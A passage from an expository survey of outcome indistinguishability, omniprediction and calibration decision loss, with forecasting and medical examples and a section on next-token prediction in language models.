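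Dwork and colleagues give an extreme example. Half of the individuals are certain to have the outcome and the other half are certain not to, but no efficient procedure can guess which half a person is in noticeably better than chance. Predicting 1/2 for everyone then passes every efficient test. They regard this prediction as the best understanding that limited computation allows, even though it is off by 1/2 for every individual. They acknowledge the drawback that someone can learn an incorrect model whose errors no efficient inspection will reveal.

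The collection of tests therefore determines how informative a predictor must be. If it contains every possible test, the largest difference in acceptance rates equals the predictor's average error, $\mathbb{E}|p^*(x)-p(x)|$, as Hu, Peale and Reingold (2022) explain in *Metric Entropy Duality and the Sample Complexity of Outcome Indistinguishability*. The test that achieves this difference accepts survivors when the prediction is too low and deaths when it is too high. It would rule out the constant prediction of 1/2, but running it requires already knowing whether each person will survive.

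A smaller collection of tests requires less information but can focus limited data on the errors that matter most. Hu and colleagues consider a self-driving car that must detect obstructions on the road. An overall error rate of 1% could consist entirely of missed vehicles and pedestrians, which is much worse than missing leaves. Designers with too little data to eliminate every error can choose tests that focus on large obstructions. A predictor with an average error of 0.2 that nearly passes these tests, with a difference of 0.01, may be better than one with an average error of 0.1 and a difference of 0.1 on the same tests.

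More detailed records also make it harder for an uninformative predictor to pass the tests. If a hospital begins to record a new blood marker, tests of the predictor that use this marker may reveal differences between patients who previously looked alike. Dwork and colleagues note that the developers can then keep correcting the existing predictor instead of starting again.

### Users' losses as tests

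Decision calibration is the special case in which the tests are users' losses. Instead of accepting or rejecting, let a test return the number

$$\ell\big(a^*_{\ell'}(p(x)),\,y\big),$$

which is the loss $\ell$ from the action that is best for a user with loss $\ell'$. Decision calibration requires the average of this number to be the same over simulated and real outcomes, for all pairs of losses in a class. *Loss Minimization through the Lens of Outcome Indistinguishability* (2022) develops this connection under the name "decision OI".

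These tests use the prediction but not the file, so they need only sample access. For the same reason, they can't detect the problem with A, whose forecast is the same every day. But a board can apply a loss test to one group at a time, for example by counting the loss only for patients over 60. A clinic can then trust its estimated loss within that group, which ordinary decision calibration doesn't guarantee. Tests can also compare the user's best response with a rule that uses the file directly, which leads to omniprediction.

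### Building a predictor that passes

Dwork and colleagues construct a predictor for any of the four levels by starting with a prediction of 1/2 for everyone and then correcting it. Whenever some test $A$ has acceptance rates that differ by more than $\varepsilon$, the algorithm makes the update

$$p(x)\;\leftarrow\; p(x)+\tfrac{\Delta}{2}\big(A(x,1)-A(x,0)\big),$$

where $\Delta$ is the real acceptance rate minus the simulated one. Any result below 0 or above 1 moves to the nearest limit.

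In the rain example, the algorithm starts from A's forecasts. If the tests can distinguish the two groups of days and the tolerance is 0.05, the first correction for the drier group lowers its forecast from 0.5 to 0.425, and after four corrections it is about 0.295. The forecast for the wetter group rises to about 0.705 in the same way. The algorithm for decision calibration would return A unchanged.

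Each correction lowers the mean squared distance between $p$ and $p^*$ by at least $3\varepsilon^2/4$. This distance starts at no more than 1/4, so there can be at most $1/(3\varepsilon^2)$ corrections, or 33 when the tolerance $\varepsilon$ is 0.1. But each round requires searching for a test that the predictor fails, and this search can be very slow if the collection of tests is large and has no helpful structure.

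The finished predictor contains a copy of every test the algorithm used to correct it. Its size is the number of elementary logical operations in its circuit. If each test has size at most $s$, a predictor of size about $s/\varepsilon^2$ is enough at the first two levels, however complicated the true probabilities are.

At the third level, the tests query the predictor. A test that makes $q$ queries contains $q$ copies of the current predictor, so each correction can multiply the predictor's size by about $q$. The final size can reach $s\cdot q^{O(1/\varepsilon^2)}$. With a tolerance of 0.1 and only two queries per test, 33 corrections could multiply the size by roughly $2^{33}$, or more than 8 billion.

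With code access, the tests may also grow with the length of the predictor's code. For files of $d$ bits and tests of polynomial size, the bound rises to $d^{\,2^{O(1/\varepsilon^2)}}$, which is doubly exponential in $1/\varepsilon^2$ but still doesn't depend on the complexity of the true probabilities. *Efficient and Private Property Testing via Indistinguishability* (2025) restates the result as the existence of "supersimulators", which can fool tests larger than themselves.

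### Why queries make an audit stronger

Dwork and colleagues also prove that some of this growth is unavoidable at the top two levels if a standard conjecture about counting cliques is true. A clique is a set of nodes in a network that all link to each other. The conjecture is that even randomised algorithms need time of order $n^{\alpha k}$, for some constant $\alpha>0$, to count the cliques of $k$ nodes in a network of $n$ nodes.

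In their construction, each case is a network together with a clique size, and the outcome is a yes-or-no fact derived from the number of cliques of that size. Counting large cliques is slow, but it is faster for someone who can already count smaller ones. For example, one can count the four-node cliques by counting the triangles among each node's neighbours, adding up those counts and dividing by four.

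The first test checks the outcomes for triangles by counting them itself. The next test checks outcomes for four-node cliques by querying the predictor about triangles, and so on up to cliques of $k$ nodes. Each test makes about $n$ queries and takes about $n^3$ steps, ignoring logarithmic factors. Yet a predictor that passes all of them with tolerance $1/(100k)$ must answer the questions about $k$-node cliques correctly, so it needs nearly as much time as counting those cliques takes. A second result relies on the milder assumption that efficient randomised algorithms can't solve every problem solvable with polynomial memory. It requires a much smaller tolerance and uses outcomes that no efficient procedure is known to generate.

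Dwork and colleagues conclude that auditors of risk scores, such as those used by courts, should at least be able to query the program instead of seeing only its past predictions. With the same computing power, an auditor who can query the program may be able to run much stronger tests. But an auditor who had to ask every question before seeing the case, and could keep only a short summary of the answers, would have no advantage over one who saw only past predictions but had a larger collection of tests.

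The result shows that past predictions are not always an adequate substitute for queries. The proof relies on artificial outcomes with exact mathematical relationships between cases, which survival data may not have, so it doesn't establish how much a medical board would gain from queries.

### Outcomes beyond yes or no

If the board wants to know how many months a patient will live, the program has to predict a whole distribution. *Beyond Bernoulli* (Dwork, Kim and colleagues, 2022) extends the definition to cover this case, including in the two versions described here. In the most demanding version, the program outputs the full distribution for each patient, simulated outcomes are drawn from it, and the tests have access to it. A simpler version fixes the shape of the distribution, such as a bell curve, and the program supplies only the mean and variance. But if real survival times don't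 follow a bell curve, an efficient test may distinguish them from simulated ones whatever mean and variance the program supplies.

Two weaker versions let the program predict the mean and variance without specifying the shape of the distribution. The stronger one requires a single way of generating outcomes, with the predicted means and variances, that passes all the tests. The other restricts the tests to those whose acceptance rates depend on a patient's outcome distribution only through its mean and variance. Each test may then require a different way of generating the outcomes.

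The link to multicalibration is less direct for variances than for means. Suppose that half of a group will live exactly 10 months and the other half exactly 30. Each patient's survival time has a variance of 0, but the variance across the group is 100. Correct individual predictions would therefore seem wrong if the board compared the average predicted variance with the group's variance. Comparing only patients with the same predicted mean avoids this problem, and the 2022 paper shows that this step is essential.

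### Next-token prediction and generated text

A language model produces text by repeatedly predicting the next token, which is a word or part of a word. This makes each token an outcome with many possible values. Farina and Perdomo (2026), in *Defensive Generation*, give an algorithm that predicts each token, sees the real one and then updates its predictions. They prove a guarantee for tests that use a fixed numerical representation $\Phi(x_t)$ of the preceding text $x_t$, such as the output of a trained network that no longer changes. Each test $h$ is linear in this representation and gives a score to every possible next token. After $T$ tokens, the average score on the real tokens differs from the average expected under the predictions by at most

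$$4\,\|h\|\sqrt{G/T},$$

where $\|h\|$ measures the size of the test and $G$ is the largest squared length of $\Phi(x_t)$. If both equal 1, a difference of at most 0.01 requires 160,000 tokens.

The guarantee holds for any sequence of tokens, even one chosen by an adversary, but it covers only one token at a time. Its strength also depends on how much of the context the representation $\Phi$ captures. If $\Phi$ were the same for every preceding text, the tests could check only overall token frequencies, and a base-rate forecaster would pass. Farina and Perdomo don't claim that the predictions are close to any true distribution.

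Ordinary training can provide a guarantee for longer passages. Cao and Vempala (2025), in *Provable Long-Range Benefits of Next-Token Prediction*, study tests that see the beginning of a real document followed by $k$ tokens, either from the same document or from the model. Each test must be one that a recurrent neural network, which reads text one token at a time and keeps a memory of earlier tokens, can carry out in a bounded time with at most $\ell$ nodes. Cao and Vempala prove that minimising the usual next-token loss, the log score, over recurrent networks of a suitable size gives a model that passes all these tests with tolerance $\varepsilon$, averaged over positions in the document. For a fixed vocabulary, the required number of nodes grows at most as $k^2(\ell+k)/\varepsilon^4$ and doesn't depend on the length of the document.

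The proof turns any successful test into an improvement of the model. If a test accepts the model's continuations more often than real ones, making the accepted continuations less likely and the rejected ones more likely lowers the next-token loss by at least $\alpha^2/(4k)$, where $\alpha$ is the difference in acceptance rates. A slightly larger network can make this change. So if moving to the next size lowers the best achievable loss by less than $\varepsilon^2/(4k)$, no allowed test has a difference above $\varepsilon$. The argument doesn't require knowing the tests. The loss is bounded below, so only a limited number of sizes can come just before a drop that large. A size chosen at random from ten times that many candidates works with probability at least 0.9.

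The theorem assumes that training finds the lowest possible loss for networks within the limits, which gradient descent doesn't guarantee. It applies to recurrent networks rather than the transformers behind most current language models, and it doesn't establish how much training data is needed. The model's running time may also be exponential in $k$. Cao and Vempala think this is unavoidable for some kinds of text, such as large numbers followed by their prime factors. As with clique counting, passing a small test can take a lot of computation. The test can check the factors by confirming that they are prime and multiplying them, but the predictor has to find them, which is believed to be intractable.

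These tests use the text but not the model's probabilities, which corresponds to the board's first level of access, so the result doesn't establish that the stated probabilities are calibrated. The tests also compare the text with the training documents, not with the facts. If those documents were full of false medical claims, the model would have to produce such claims at a similar rate to pass a test that can recognise them.

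Indistinguishability can also serve directly as a training signal. *Agnostic Learning by Imitating* (2026) traces the idea of learning by fooling observers to Alan Turing's imitation game of 1950, in which a machine tries to pass as human. In *Uncovering the Turing Test's Latent Signal* (2026), a small language model answered questions and received a higher reward when a stronger model judged the answer to be its own. The small model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, never saw correct answers or the stronger model's responses, but its accuracy on new questions rose by 12.4 percentage points in commonsense reasoning, 13.0 in mathematics, 5.4 in programming and 11.9 in writing database queries.

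This experiment used only one test, the stronger model's judgment, so it doesn't show whether the results would hold under other tests. The reward also always favours a higher acceptance rate, whereas outcome indistinguishability requires the stronger model to accept the small model's answers at the same rate as its own. In commonsense reasoning, the stronger model recognised only 34.7% of its own answers, while its acceptance rate for the small model's answers rose from 17.6% to 22.3% during training. Further training could in principle push that rate above 34.7%, making the two models' answers distinguishable again. In 2025, Gopalan and Hu still listed finding an efficient and meaningful definition of calibration for generative models as an open problem.

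## Omniprediction: one predictor compared with the best rule for each loss

A weather service sells the same rain forecasts to farmers, builders and event organisers. Each customer could instead fit a rule to past data to suit their own losses, such as "carry the umbrella when the barometer is low". Omniprediction requires the forecasts to serve every customer about as well as the best such rule for that customer's losses, even though the service doesn't know those losses when it builds the predictor. Hu and colleagues note that a loss may even depend on something nobody knows at that point, such as a future market price.

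### The promise

Let $x$ be everything the service can observe about a day, and let $p(x)$ be its forecast. A benchmark class $\mathcal{F}$ is a collection of rules $f$ that choose an action directly from $x$. The predictor is an omnipredictor for a class of losses $\mathcal{L}$ and the benchmark class $\mathcal{F}$, with tolerance $\varepsilon$, if

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\ell(a^*_\ell(p(x)),y)\big]\;\le\;\min_{f\in\mathcal{F}}\mathbb{E}\big[\ell(f(x),y)\big]+\varepsilon\quad\text{for every }\ell\in\mathcal{L}.$$

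The same predictor must be used for every loss, even though the best rule may differ from one loss to the next. Decision calibration's "no regret" guarantee compares users only with rules that depend on the forecast, so forecaster A can provide it. The rules in $\mathcal{F}$, however, can use information that the forecast leaves out.

A predictor that always gave the true probability would be an omnipredictor for every loss and every benchmark class. The problem is to find an omnipredictor from data without knowing the true probabilities.

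### The route through multicalibration

Parikshit Gopalan and several colleagues introduced the idea in *Omnipredictors* (2021) and proved that a multicalibrated predictor is an omnipredictor for all losses that are convex in the action and Lipschitz, meaning that a small change in the action changes the loss only slightly. The actions here are numbers, such as how much ice cream to stock. Multicalibration requires that, among days with the same forecast, the output of each rule $f$ is uncorrelated with whether it rains.

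To see why this is enough, take the days with forecast $q$, on which it rains with frequency $q$. Let $m_1$ be the average action that $f$ recommends on the rainy ones, and $m_0$ its average on the dry ones. With a convex loss, taking the average action every time is no worse than varying the action around it, so the average loss of $f$ on these days is at least

$$q\,\ell(m_1,1)+(1-q)\,\ell(m_0,0).$$

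If $f$'s output is uncorrelated with rain, then $m_1=m_0$, and the expression is the loss from taking one fixed action on all these days. No fixed action beats the best response to $q$, so the rule gains nothing from the extra information it uses. If the correlation is only close to zero, $m_1$ and $m_0$ differ slightly, and the Lipschitz condition keeps the effect on the loss small.

### The argument through simulated outcomes

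*Loss Minimization through the Lens of Outcome Indistinguishability* gives a more direct argument, which doesn't need convexity. It extends the reasoning behind decision calibration's "no regret" promise to rules that use $x$. In the simulated world, where the forecasts are the true probabilities, no rule can have a lower average loss than the best response. Suppose also that the best response and the rule $f$ each have about the same loss in the simulated world as in the real one. Then

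$$\text{real loss of } a^*_\ell \;\approx\; \text{simulated loss of } a^*_\ell \;\le\; \text{simulated loss of } f \;\approx\; \text{real loss of } f.$$

Decision indistinguishability requires the first approximation to hold for every loss in $\mathcal{L}$. This is the accurate loss estimation guarantee from decision calibration. Hypothesis indistinguishability requires the second approximation to hold for every loss and every rule in the benchmark class. If the errors in the two approximations are at most $\varepsilon_1$ and $\varepsilon_2$, the predictor is an omnipredictor with tolerance $\varepsilon_1+\varepsilon_2$.

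The paper combines the two into a single condition, loss indistinguishability. Its tests measure how much a user saves by following the forecast instead of $f$:

$$u_{\ell,f}=\ell(f(x),y)-\ell(a^*_\ell(p(x)),y).$$

The average reduction in loss must be the same in both worlds, up to $\varepsilon$. It is never negative in the simulated world, so it is at least $-\varepsilon$ in the real one, as the definition of an omnipredictor requires.

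Both halves reduce to conditions on the forecast errors. Write $\partial\ell(a)=\ell(a,1)-\ell(a,0)$ for the amount that rain adds to the loss from action $a$. For the umbrella user, who loses 1 for either mistake, this is $-1$ with the umbrella and $1$ without it. For any way of choosing actions, the simulated loss minus the real loss is

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(p(x)-y)\,\partial\ell(\text{action})\big].$$

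Decision indistinguishability is a form of calibration because the weight $\partial\ell$ depends only on the forecast when the action is the best response. Hypothesis indistinguishability is a form of multiaccuracy because the action comes from $f$, which makes the weight depend on $x$. *From Pseudorandomness to Multi-Group Fairness and Back* (2023) proves omniprediction from the same two conditions and extends it to losses that depend on the individual. Such a loss could account for a treatment having worse side effects in older patients.

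### How far the reward for information reaches

Suppose the barometer is low on the rainier half of the days and high on the drier half, and the benchmark class contains the rule of carrying an umbrella when it is low. Forecaster A predicts 0.5 every day. With outcomes simulated from A's predictions, it rains on half the days whatever the barometer shows, so the rule has a loss of 0.5. With real outcomes, the rule has a loss of 0.2. A therefore fails hypothesis indistinguishability by 0.3. It still satisfies decision indistinguishability exactly, because someone who follows A expects a loss of 0.5 and incurs 0.5, but that person would do better to follow the barometer rule. Forecaster B passes both tests, because the rule's loss is 0.2 with both simulated and real outcomes.

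But A fails only because the benchmark class contains a rule that distinguishes between the two groups. If each rule in the class always takes one fixed action, A is a perfect omnipredictor for every loss, since the best response to the overall frequency is the best fixed action.

Even a class of rules that use the right instruments may be too simple. Suppose it rains exactly when either the barometer is low or the wind is from the west, but not both, and the four combinations are equally common. Someone who looks at both instruments can predict the rain perfectly. But it rains on half the days with a low barometer and half the days with a high one, and the same is true for each wind direction. A is therefore again a perfect omnipredictor against all rules that use a single instrument. A service that advertises omniprediction has to say which rules its forecasts are compared with, because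 customers who could use better rules have no guarantee that the forecasts are worth buying.

### Calibrated multiaccuracy

A predictor satisfies calibrated multiaccuracy if it is calibrated overall and its errors are uncorrelated with the output of each benchmark rule. The second condition is called multiaccuracy. Multicalibration is stronger because it requires multiaccuracy separately at every forecast value. Calibrated multiaccuracy for the rules alone may not be enough for omniprediction, which also requires the predictor to be multiaccurate for the weights $\partial\ell(f(x))$.

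It is enough for the losses used to fit generalised linear models, such as linear and logistic regression. These models compute a score $t$ as a weighted sum of features, then apply an increasing function to get a prediction. The loss that matches this function is $g(t)-yt$, where $g$ is the function's integral. Rain changes this loss by $-t$, so the weight is the negative of the rule's output. For linear regression, $g(t)=t^2/2$, and the loss is half the squared error apart from a term that doesn't depend on $t$.

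It is also enough for every bounded loss if the rules only answer yes or no, as the barometer rule does. Any function of a yes-or-no answer can take only two values, so it equals a constant plus a multiple of the answer. Other combinations of rules and losses need calibration plus a stronger form of multiaccuracy, as *Loss Minimization through the Lens of Outcome Indistinguishability* works out:

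| Benchmark rules | Losses | Errors must be uncorrelated with |
|---|---|---|
| Numerical | Matching losses of generalised linear models | The rule's output |
| Yes or no | All bounded losses | The rule's output |
| Decision trees of limited size | All bounded losses | The tree's output |
| Numerical | $p$-th power of the error | Powers of the output up to $p$ |
| Numerical | Lipschitz, not necessarily convex | Whether the output falls in a given narrow interval |
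| Numerical | All bounded losses | Every bounded function of the output |

The last row can be very demanding. For example, if the rules are linear, the functions of their output include every way of splitting the cases with a flat boundary. Searching over these splits is the same hard problem that makes decision calibration slow.

An algorithm can achieve calibrated multiaccuracy by alternating between two repairs. It looks for a rule that correlates with the current errors and uses it to correct the predictions, then recalibrates them. Each repair lowers the squared error, so the process has to stop. Starting from A's forecasts, it would find the barometer rule and move towards B. Most of the computation goes into searching for correlated rules. If each successful search finds a correlation of at least $\sigma$, the algorithm needs on the order of $1/\sigma^2$ searches, about as many as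 for multiaccuracy alone. The best bound the paper gives for multicalibration with error $\alpha$ is of order $1/(\alpha^2\sigma^4)$. If $\alpha$ and $\sigma$ are both 0.1, that is a million searches for multicalibration and 100 for calibrated multiaccuracy, ignoring constants.

The paper's implementation took fewer than 100 lines of Python. In preliminary experiments with several common losses, its predictor was always competitive with the best linear predictor fitted to each loss, and sometimes did better.

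However, multicalibration does not give users every guarantee that loss indistinguishability does. The paper constructs a perfectly multicalibrated predictor that is an omnipredictor for a range of convex losses but fails loss indistinguishability by 4/9 when the loss is the fourth power of the error. Someone with that loss would do as well as the best rule, but the simulation would give the wrong value for how much following the forecast reduced their loss.

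### Omnipredictors that are wrong on average

The proofs so far use some form of calibration, but omniprediction doesn't require it. Casacuberta, Gopalan and colleagues (2026) show this in *Multigroup Fairness and Omniprediction*. If every forecast moves towards the true probability, no user's average loss goes up. So a predictor is also an omnipredictor if its forecast in every case lies between a given omnipredictor's forecast and the true probability.

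A is an omnipredictor against the benchmark of fixed actions. C is too, despite being miscalibrated, because its forecasts of 0.4 and 0.6 lie between A's 0.5 and the true frequencies of 0.2 and 0.8. A forecaster who says 0.5 on the drier days and 0.8 on the rainier ones is also an omnipredictor, although the average forecast is 0.65 and it rains only half the time. Given these forecasts, the umbrella user carries the umbrella every day, expects a loss of 0.35 and incurs 0.5. Omniprediction guarantees only that this loss is no worse than that of the best fixed action.

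Casacuberta and colleagues prove that the same can happen with much richer benchmark classes. They need only an outcome that is certain for each individual but nearly uncorrelated with every rule in the class. Predicting 1/2 for everyone is then an omnipredictor for all convex, Lipschitz losses. When half the individuals have the outcome, raising the prediction to 1 for that half gives another omnipredictor, whose average prediction is 0.75.

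Suppose the benchmark class includes a neutral action, such as staying at home, whose loss is 0.5 whatever the outcome. Its loss is the same in both worlds, so a test that compares the best response with staying at home fails whenever the user misestimates the loss of the best response. Casacuberta and colleagues use this to prove that loss indistinguishability with error $\alpha$ implies decision indistinguishability with the same error and hypothesis indistinguishability with error $2\alpha$. A user who wants to know their loss in advance therefore needs loss indistinguishability, while one who only wants to match the best rule can accept a weaker condition. Casacuberta and colleagues suggest that algorithms that aim for the stronger condition may be less efficient than they could be.

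Some of these algorithms need less data because they relax the calibration half. As the forecast of rain rises, a user's best response moves towards actions that do relatively better in the rain, so $\partial\ell(a^*_\ell(p))$ never rises. Any such function is a combination of step functions, so it is enough that the errors nearly cancel among all forecasts below each cut-off. Noarov and Roth (2026) give a short proof in *Optimal Deterministic Multicalibration and Omniprediction* that, for losses between 0 and 1, the error in a user's loss estimate is at most three times the largest error at any cut-off. The expected calibration error is harder to keep small because it adds up the sizes of the errors at each forecast value, so errors at different values cannot cancel.

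The difference matters most when the service must forecast one day at a time, possibly against an adversary who picks the weather. *Oracle Efficient Online Multicalibration and Omniprediction* (2023) studied this setting through multicalibration. *Omniprediction for All Mixable Proper Losses and Beyond* (2026) reports that later algorithms limit every user's total regret over $T$ days to about $\sqrt{T\log(|\mathcal{F}||\mathcal{L}|)}$, for finite classes of rules and arbitrary bounded losses. With a million rules and a thousand losses, reaching an average regret of 0.01 takes about 200,000 days, ignoring constants and further logarithms. No method can reduce expected calibration error at the rate $1/\sqrt{T}$ in this setting.

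### Regret after each action, and non-linear losses

A user who follows an omnipredictor can still make an obvious mistake. For example, C is an omnipredictor against fixed actions, but the user with the raincoat would do better to go without protection whenever C's forecasts lead them to choose the coat.

Lu, Roth and Shi (2025), in *Sample Efficient Omniprediction and Downstream Swap Regret for Non-Linear Losses*, combine omniprediction with swap regret to rule out such mistakes. Their benchmark assigns a separate rule $f_a$ to each action $a$ that the user might take. If $a_t$ is the user's action on day $t$, the decision swap regret is at most $\varepsilon$ if

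$$\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\big[\ell(a_t,y_t)-\ell(f_{a_t}(x_t),y_t)\big]\le\varepsilon$$

for every loss in the class and every assignment of rules. Using the same rule for every action gives omniprediction, and using only fixed actions gives ordinary swap regret.

For losses that are linear in the outcome, two conditions are enough for omniprediction. The first, a version of decision calibration, requires the forecasts to match the outcomes on average over the days when a user takes a given action. The second, decision cross calibration, requires the same over the days when the user takes action $a$ while a benchmark rule recommends action $b$. The user can then correctly estimate the average loss from either action over those days. Since the user chose $a$ each day because it looked best, switching to $b$ wouldn't have helped on average.

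When a loss is non-linear in the outcome, a forecast of the average outcome may not be enough to choose the best action. Suppose a farmer's outcome is the season's rainfall $y$, scaled from 0 to 1. Without irrigation, the farmer's loss is $1-2y$ if $y$ is below 0.5 and zero otherwise. With irrigation, the loss is always 0.2. In one region the rainfall is always 0.5, while in another it is 0 or 1 equally often. Average rainfall is the same in both regions, but the farmer should irrigate only in the second, where the average loss without irrigation is 0.5.

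Lu and colleagues therefore have the service predict the averages of several functions of the outcome, chosen so that every loss in the class is approximately a weighted sum of them. For squared loss, $(a-y)^2=a^2-2ay+y^2$, so the averages of $y$ and $y^2$ are enough. For an arbitrary Lipschitz loss, the service can divide the possible outcomes into a fine grid and predict the probability of each cell. The number of cells grows exponentially with the number $d$ of quantities in the outcome, but some families of losses need far fewer functions:

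| Loss as a function of the outcome | Rounds needed for regret $\varepsilon$ |
|---|---|
| Lipschitz, $d$ quantities | $\varepsilon^{-(d+2)}$ |
| Convex and Lipschitz, one quantity | $\varepsilon^{-8/3}$ |
| Sum of $p$-th powers of errors | $\varepsilon^{-2}$ |
| Cobb–Douglas (a product of powers of the quantities) | $\varepsilon^{-(2+\ln d)}$ |
| Leontief (set by the scarcest quantity) | less than $\varepsilon^{-18}$ |

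These rates hold for a fixed number of actions and omit logarithms and factors that depend on $d$, which are exponential in the Leontief case. They are still a large improvement over the earlier method for numerical outcomes, which needed a number of examples exponential in $1/\varepsilon$ even for a single quantity and convex losses.

### Removing the coin flips

Lu and colleagues turn their day-by-day algorithm into a predictor trained on past data by keeping the prediction function from every round and picking one at random for each new case. Two patients with identical files could then get different predictions. Noarov and Roth object that this randomness makes predictions hard to audit and reproduce, and that it fits poorly with the idea of a trustworthy predictor.

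Simply fixing the coin flips in advance can break the guarantee. In Noarov and Roth's example, two kinds of case are equally common, and the event never happens in the first kind and always happens in the second. For the first kind, the predictor predicts 1/3 with probability 2/3 and otherwise predicts 2/3. For the second kind, these probabilities are swapped. The predictor is perfectly calibrated, since the event happens in a third of the cases where it predicts 1/3 and in two thirds of the cases where it predicts 2/3. But if the flips are fixed so that every case of a given kind gets the same prediction, either 1/3 or 2/3, the expected calibration error is at least 1/6.

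Cases that recur often cause the trouble. If every case is rare, the effects of fixing the flips average out. If a case is very common, the service can estimate its outcome frequency directly. Many cases may be too common for the effects to average out but too rare for a direct estimate. Noarov and Roth give every recurring case a confidence interval for its outcome frequency, which narrows as the case appears more often in the data, and allow only predictions near this interval. Predictions for common cases then have little randomness left, so fixing one random draw for each small group of cases adds little error.

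The resulting predictor is deterministic, meaning it always gives the same answer for the same case. It needs about $(\log N+\log(1/\varepsilon))/\varepsilon^2$ examples, where $N$ is the number of functions needed to represent the weights $\partial\ell(f(x))$. This matches the best randomised omnipredictors up to logarithmic factors. The earlier deterministic method for general losses needed about $d/\varepsilon^4+\varepsilon^{-10}\log(1/\varepsilon)$ examples, where $d$ measures the complexity of the weights. At a tolerance of $\varepsilon=0.1$, $\varepsilon^{-2}$ is 100 and $\varepsilon^{-10}$ is ten billion. For multicalibration, the property first used to achieve omniprediction, the same technique lowers the number of examples a deterministic predictor needs from about $\varepsilon^{-6}$ to $\varepsilon^{-3}$, which is optimal but still more than omniprediction needs.

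### More than two classes

If the outcome is one of $k$ classes, the results of Lu and colleagues imply that about $\varepsilon^{-(4k+2)}$ examples are enough for a finite benchmark class and a tolerance of $\varepsilon$. In February 2026, Hu and colleagues reduced this to about $\varepsilon^{-(k+1)}$ and allowed infinite benchmark classes, including all linear rules with bounded weights. For three outcome classes and a tolerance of 0.1, the leading factor falls from $10^{14}$ to $10^4$. The number of examples doesn't depend on how many features the rules use. It still grows exponentially with the number of outcome classes, and a known lower bound makes this unavoidable for any method that relies on full calibration and multiaccuracy.

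In *Omniprediction with the Minimum Number of Linear Scores*, Bateni, Hadizadeh and colleagues (2026) study predictors of yes-or-no outcomes that have the form $p(x)=\rho(w\cdot x)$. Such a predictor adds up weighted features into one score and converts it to a probability with a function $\rho$ that never decreases. An efficient method from 2025 combined about $1/\varepsilon^2$ such models, and the researchers who developed it asked whether one could be enough. Bateni and colleagues prove that one is enough, with no error, for matching losses under mild smoothness conditions and linear benchmark rules with bounded weights. Their result concerns what such a model can represent if one knows the full distribution of cases and outcomes.

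The result is surprising because *Loss Minimization through the Lens of Outcome Indistinguishability* had shown that no method that outputs a single model of this kind can always achieve calibrated multiaccuracy. The two results are compatible because an omnipredictor doesn't have to be calibrated or multiaccurate. The new proof needs only a one-sided inequality, which follows from fitting the predictor by least squares.

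With $k$ classes, the predictor needs $k-1$ scores, or one per feature if there are fewer than $k-1$ features. With fewer scores, in the worst case, some user would do worse than the best linear rule. To learn the predictor from data, about $\varepsilon^{-2}$ examples are enough for two or three classes, and about $\varepsilon^{-(k-1)}$ for more. For four classes that is $\varepsilon^{-3}$, compared with $\varepsilon^{-5}$ for Hu and colleagues, but their result covers a broader range of losses, including the log score, and gives an explicit algorithm that runs in polynomial time for a fixed number of classes. The learner of Bateni and colleagues searches a finite list of candidates, with no general guarantee that this is fast.

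They also prove that $\varepsilon^{-2}$ is the best possible rate for any fixed number of classes when the features satisfy a geometric condition. This condition holds, for example, if each case belongs to one of several separate categories. For general features and four or more classes, the best rate is still unknown.

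## Calibration decision loss: measuring the harm of miscalibration to an unknown user

A weather service publishes a probability of rain every morning without knowing who uses it or what they stand to lose. At the end of the year, an auditor must measure the service's error from the forecasts and the weather records. One way is to find the user, among all those with bounded losses, whom the forecasts served worst. Which user that is depends on what users could have followed instead of the forecasts.

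### Comparing with the best constant forecast

Kleinberg, Paes Leme and colleagues (2023), in *U-Calibration*, compare the service with a base-rate forecaster who somehow knows the year's frequency of rain in advance and states it every day. The U-calibration error is the most that any user lost by following the service instead:

$$\mathrm{UCal}=\max_{\ell}\Big(\mathbb{E}\big[\ell(a^*_\ell(p),y)\big]-\min_b\,\mathbb{E}\big[\ell(b,y)\big]\Big).$$

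Here $\ell$ ranges over all losses between 0 and 1, and the averages are over days. The best response to the overall frequency is the best fixed action, so this quantity is the largest external regret of any user. In omniprediction terms, the benchmark class contains only fixed actions.

A good squared error doesn't guarantee that this number is small. Suppose dry and rainy days alternate, starting with a dry one, and the service always forecasts rain with a probability equal to the fraction of days it has rained so far. Its squared error approaches 0.25, the same as for a constant forecast of 0.5. But from the second day on, its forecast is below 0.5 before every rainy day and exactly 0.5 before every dry one. A user who carries an umbrella when the forecast is 0.5 or above is wrong on each of those days, while always or never carrying one would have been wrong on only half the days. Kleinberg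 and colleagues prove more generally that doing well on one scoring rule can't guarantee low regret for every user. They also show that the auditor can find the U-calibration error to within a factor of two by checking only users with two actions, one threshold at a time.

Forecasts with a low U-calibration error can still mislead users who take them at face value. Hu and Wu give the example of a forecaster who says 1/4 on half the days, when it never rains, and 3/4 on the other half, when it always does. Two-action users with a threshold between the two forecasts always do the right thing, and other two-action users do the same as they would with a constant forecast of 0.5. Nobody is worse off than with the constant, so the U-calibration error is zero. But suppose a user loses 1 for each umbrella mistake and can stay at home instead at a loss of 0.24. The forecasts imply an expected loss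 of at least 0.25 from going out, so this user stays at home every day. Correcting the forecasts to 0 and 1 would reduce the loss to zero.

Forecaster C also has a U-calibration error of zero, because nobody does better with A's constant forecast than with C's.

### Comparing with the recalibrated forecast

Hu and Wu's calibration decision loss (CDL) changes the benchmark. Let $r(p)$ be the frequency of rain on the days with forecast $p$. CDL is the most that any user could have saved if the service had replaced each forecast with this frequency:

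$$\mathrm{CDL}=\max_{\ell}\ \mathbb{E}\big[\ell(a^*_\ell(p),y)-\ell(a^*_\ell(r(p)),y)\big].$$

The losses must again lie between 0 and 1, since otherwise doubling a user's stakes would double the error. CDL is zero only for a calibrated forecaster and is never below the U-calibration error.

Recalibration turns C's forecasts into B's, which does not reduce the loss of the user who acts at 0.5. But a user who loses 1 when caught in the rain and just under 2/3 when carrying an umbrella needlessly has a threshold just under 0.4, so with C they carry the umbrella every day. On the days when C forecasts 0.4, it rains only a fifth of the time. Carrying the umbrella on those days gives an average loss of about 0.53, while leaving it at home would give 0.2. Recalibration would reduce this user's loss by about 1/3 on half the days, or 1/6 a day on average.

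No user with two actions could save more than that, but a user with three can. Someone who loses 1 for each umbrella mistake and just under 0.4 by staying at home would stay at home every day using C's forecasts. With the recalibrated forecasts, they would go out and lose 0.2 on average. This saves them nearly 0.2, and no bounded loss allows a saving above 0.2, so C's CDL is 0.2. As with U-calibration, checking one threshold at a time gives CDL to within a factor of two. Hu and Wu also give a linear program that computes CDL exactly, including for more than two outcomes.

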